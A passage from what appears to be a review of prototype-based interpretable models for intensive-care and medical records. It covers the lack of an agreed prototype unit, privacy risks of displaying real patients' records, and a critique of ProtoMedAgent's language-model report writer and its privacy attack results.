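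CTPD isn't guaranteed to find such events. Its training rewards similar prototype encodings for the vital signs and notes of the same stay, and different ones for different stays. The model could do this with any feature that both modalities share, including one no doctor would recognize.

The lack of an agreed unit is probably a bigger obstacle than missing values because it affects every later step. Without one, it is unclear what projection should retrieve, what the display should show, and what people should judge in a user study.

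### The pull of image benchmarks

Image studies are also much easier to produce, because a network designed to recognize birds can process X-rays with hardly any changes. Le and colleagues counted 486 medical studies, of which 434 were on image classification or segmentation. They note that many of these apply an existing design to new data without changing how the prototypes work.

Bird photographs also come with labels for body parts, which researchers use to test whether a prototype stands for one thing. The intensive care tasks have labels only for outcomes, such as death or a diagnosis, so researchers have no standard way to show that one prototype for "recovering breathing" is better than another.

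Researchers have put a lot of work into medical prototypes, nearly all of it on images, so a general lack of interest can't be the reason. The number of medical imaging studies using prototypes rose from 42 in 2023 to 129 in 2025, even though publications on part-prototype models peaked in 2023 at the venues that Elhadri and colleagues searched.

There is also no standard test for explanations that span modalities. If a display attributes 70% of a match to the scan and 30% to the note, a good test would remove the matching evidence from each in turn and check whether the similarity falls accordingly. ProtoDoctor's evaluation doesn't include such a test, and CTPD doesn't produce this kind of explanation. The lack of a standard test probably isn't why so few models have been tested on mixed records, however, since image models became popular with very few faithfulness tests.

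### Showing a real patient's record

Projection creates a privacy problem for patient records that hardly matters for bird photos. Each training example the model displays is a real patient's record, which must be kept for as long as the model displays it. If another hospital installs the model, it must receive those records too.

ProtoPatient (van Aken and colleagues) shows, for the man hit by a bicycle, phrases from an earlier patient's note describing being struck by a vehicle, a loss of consciousness, a coma score of 10 and a cerebral hemorrhage. Removing the name does little to hide that earlier patient's identity from a reader who already knows about the accident.

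Mixed records are more revealing because each added detail narrows down who the patient could be. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 past patients, and the display gives a patient's sex, one of ten age bands and one of five weight groups. That makes 100 combinations, with an average of 100 patients in each. Adding three blood results, each shown as low, normal or high, makes 2,700 combinations, with an average of fewer than four patients in each. Many combinations would match only one patient.

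One alternative is to show an invented patient. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) allows for synthetic prototypes if people can still interpret them, for example because the laboratory values stay within plausible ranges. But values that are each plausible can still be impossible in combination, and the doctor would no longer know that such a patient existed.

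None of the intensive care papers gives privacy as a reason for the lack of multimodal models. Privacy concerns are more likely to keep a finished model out of hospitals than to stop researchers from building one on public data.

### Turning matches into a written report

Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and colleagues (2026) try to address privacy and readability together in *ProtoMedAgent*. Their system leaves ProtoMedX and its predictions unchanged and uses language models to turn the matches into a clinical report. A language model that simply receives the patient's data and the retrieved cases tends to invent similarities that support the prediction.

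ProtoMedAgent first converts each past case into a card. An image-reading model describes the scan several times under different prompts, and the system keeps only the consistent statements. It adds the patient's record, with exact values replaced by ranges. The system makes the same kind of card for the new patient, and ordinary code compares the two. If the new patient's card lists "uneven density" and "previous fracture" and the past patient's lists "uneven density" and "arthritis", then "uneven density" is shared and the other two items are differences.

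One language model then writes a report from these lists, and a critic checks it for unsupported claims and sends it back for correction. The table compares the result with a language model that received the retrieved cases directly and with one fine-tuned for the task. The last column shows how often an attack finds the past patient's identified record.

| Report writer | Claimed differences that were correct | Actual differences mentioned | Past patient identified |
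|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with retrieved cases | 46.2% | 41.5% | 39.3% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 63.1% | 58.9% | 38.1% |
| ProtoMedAgent | 91.2% | 78.0% | 34.5% |

The improvement in accuracy is large, but a claim counts as "correct" if it agrees with the cards. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues prove that an accepted report can't contain unsupported comparisons if the critic never makes a mistake. Since about 9% of the claimed differences were still wrong, the critic evidently does make mistakes in practice. The image descriptions could also be wrong, and a report that agrees with them would still count as correct.

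The measure also doesn't show whether the listed similarities led to the diagnosis. In one example, ProtoMedX classified an 88-year-old woman as having osteopenia with 69.6% confidence, but its estimate of her T-score was −0.8, which is in the normal range. The report mentions that the estimate is close to the threshold and then gives several reasons to favor osteopenia. These reasons may be medically sound, but the language model wrote them after ProtoMedX had made the prediction, so they are a post hoc explanation of a model that was supposed to be interpretable by design.

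To protect past patients, the system shows a card only if at least five training records share its combination of ranges and descriptions, and those records include at least two different values of a sensitive attribute. Without the second rule, all five patients could have the same sensitive condition, and knowing that someone was among them would reveal it. Only 32 of the 54 candidate cards passed. Requiring three different values would have hidden all 54.

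In theory, the rule of five limits an attacker without outside knowledge to a one-in-five chance of picking the right record. In the test, the attack succeeded 34.5% of the time, so the attacker evidently had other information. This is only 4.8 points better than with the unprotected language model.

A second attack was meant to reveal whether a patient's data had been used to build the system. Its accuracy fell from 51.2% to 41.4%, which Lopez Pellicer and colleagues count as an improvement. But if half of the tested patients were in the data, 51.2% is already close to chance. An attacker could also reverse every answer from the 41.4% attack and be right 58.6% of the time.

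Hiding the cards also makes the explanation less complete. The 22 hidden cases can still count toward the diagnosis, so a report may omit a past patient whose case contributed to it. The hidden cases are mostly the rare ones, which doctors are most likely to need when they have an unusual patient.
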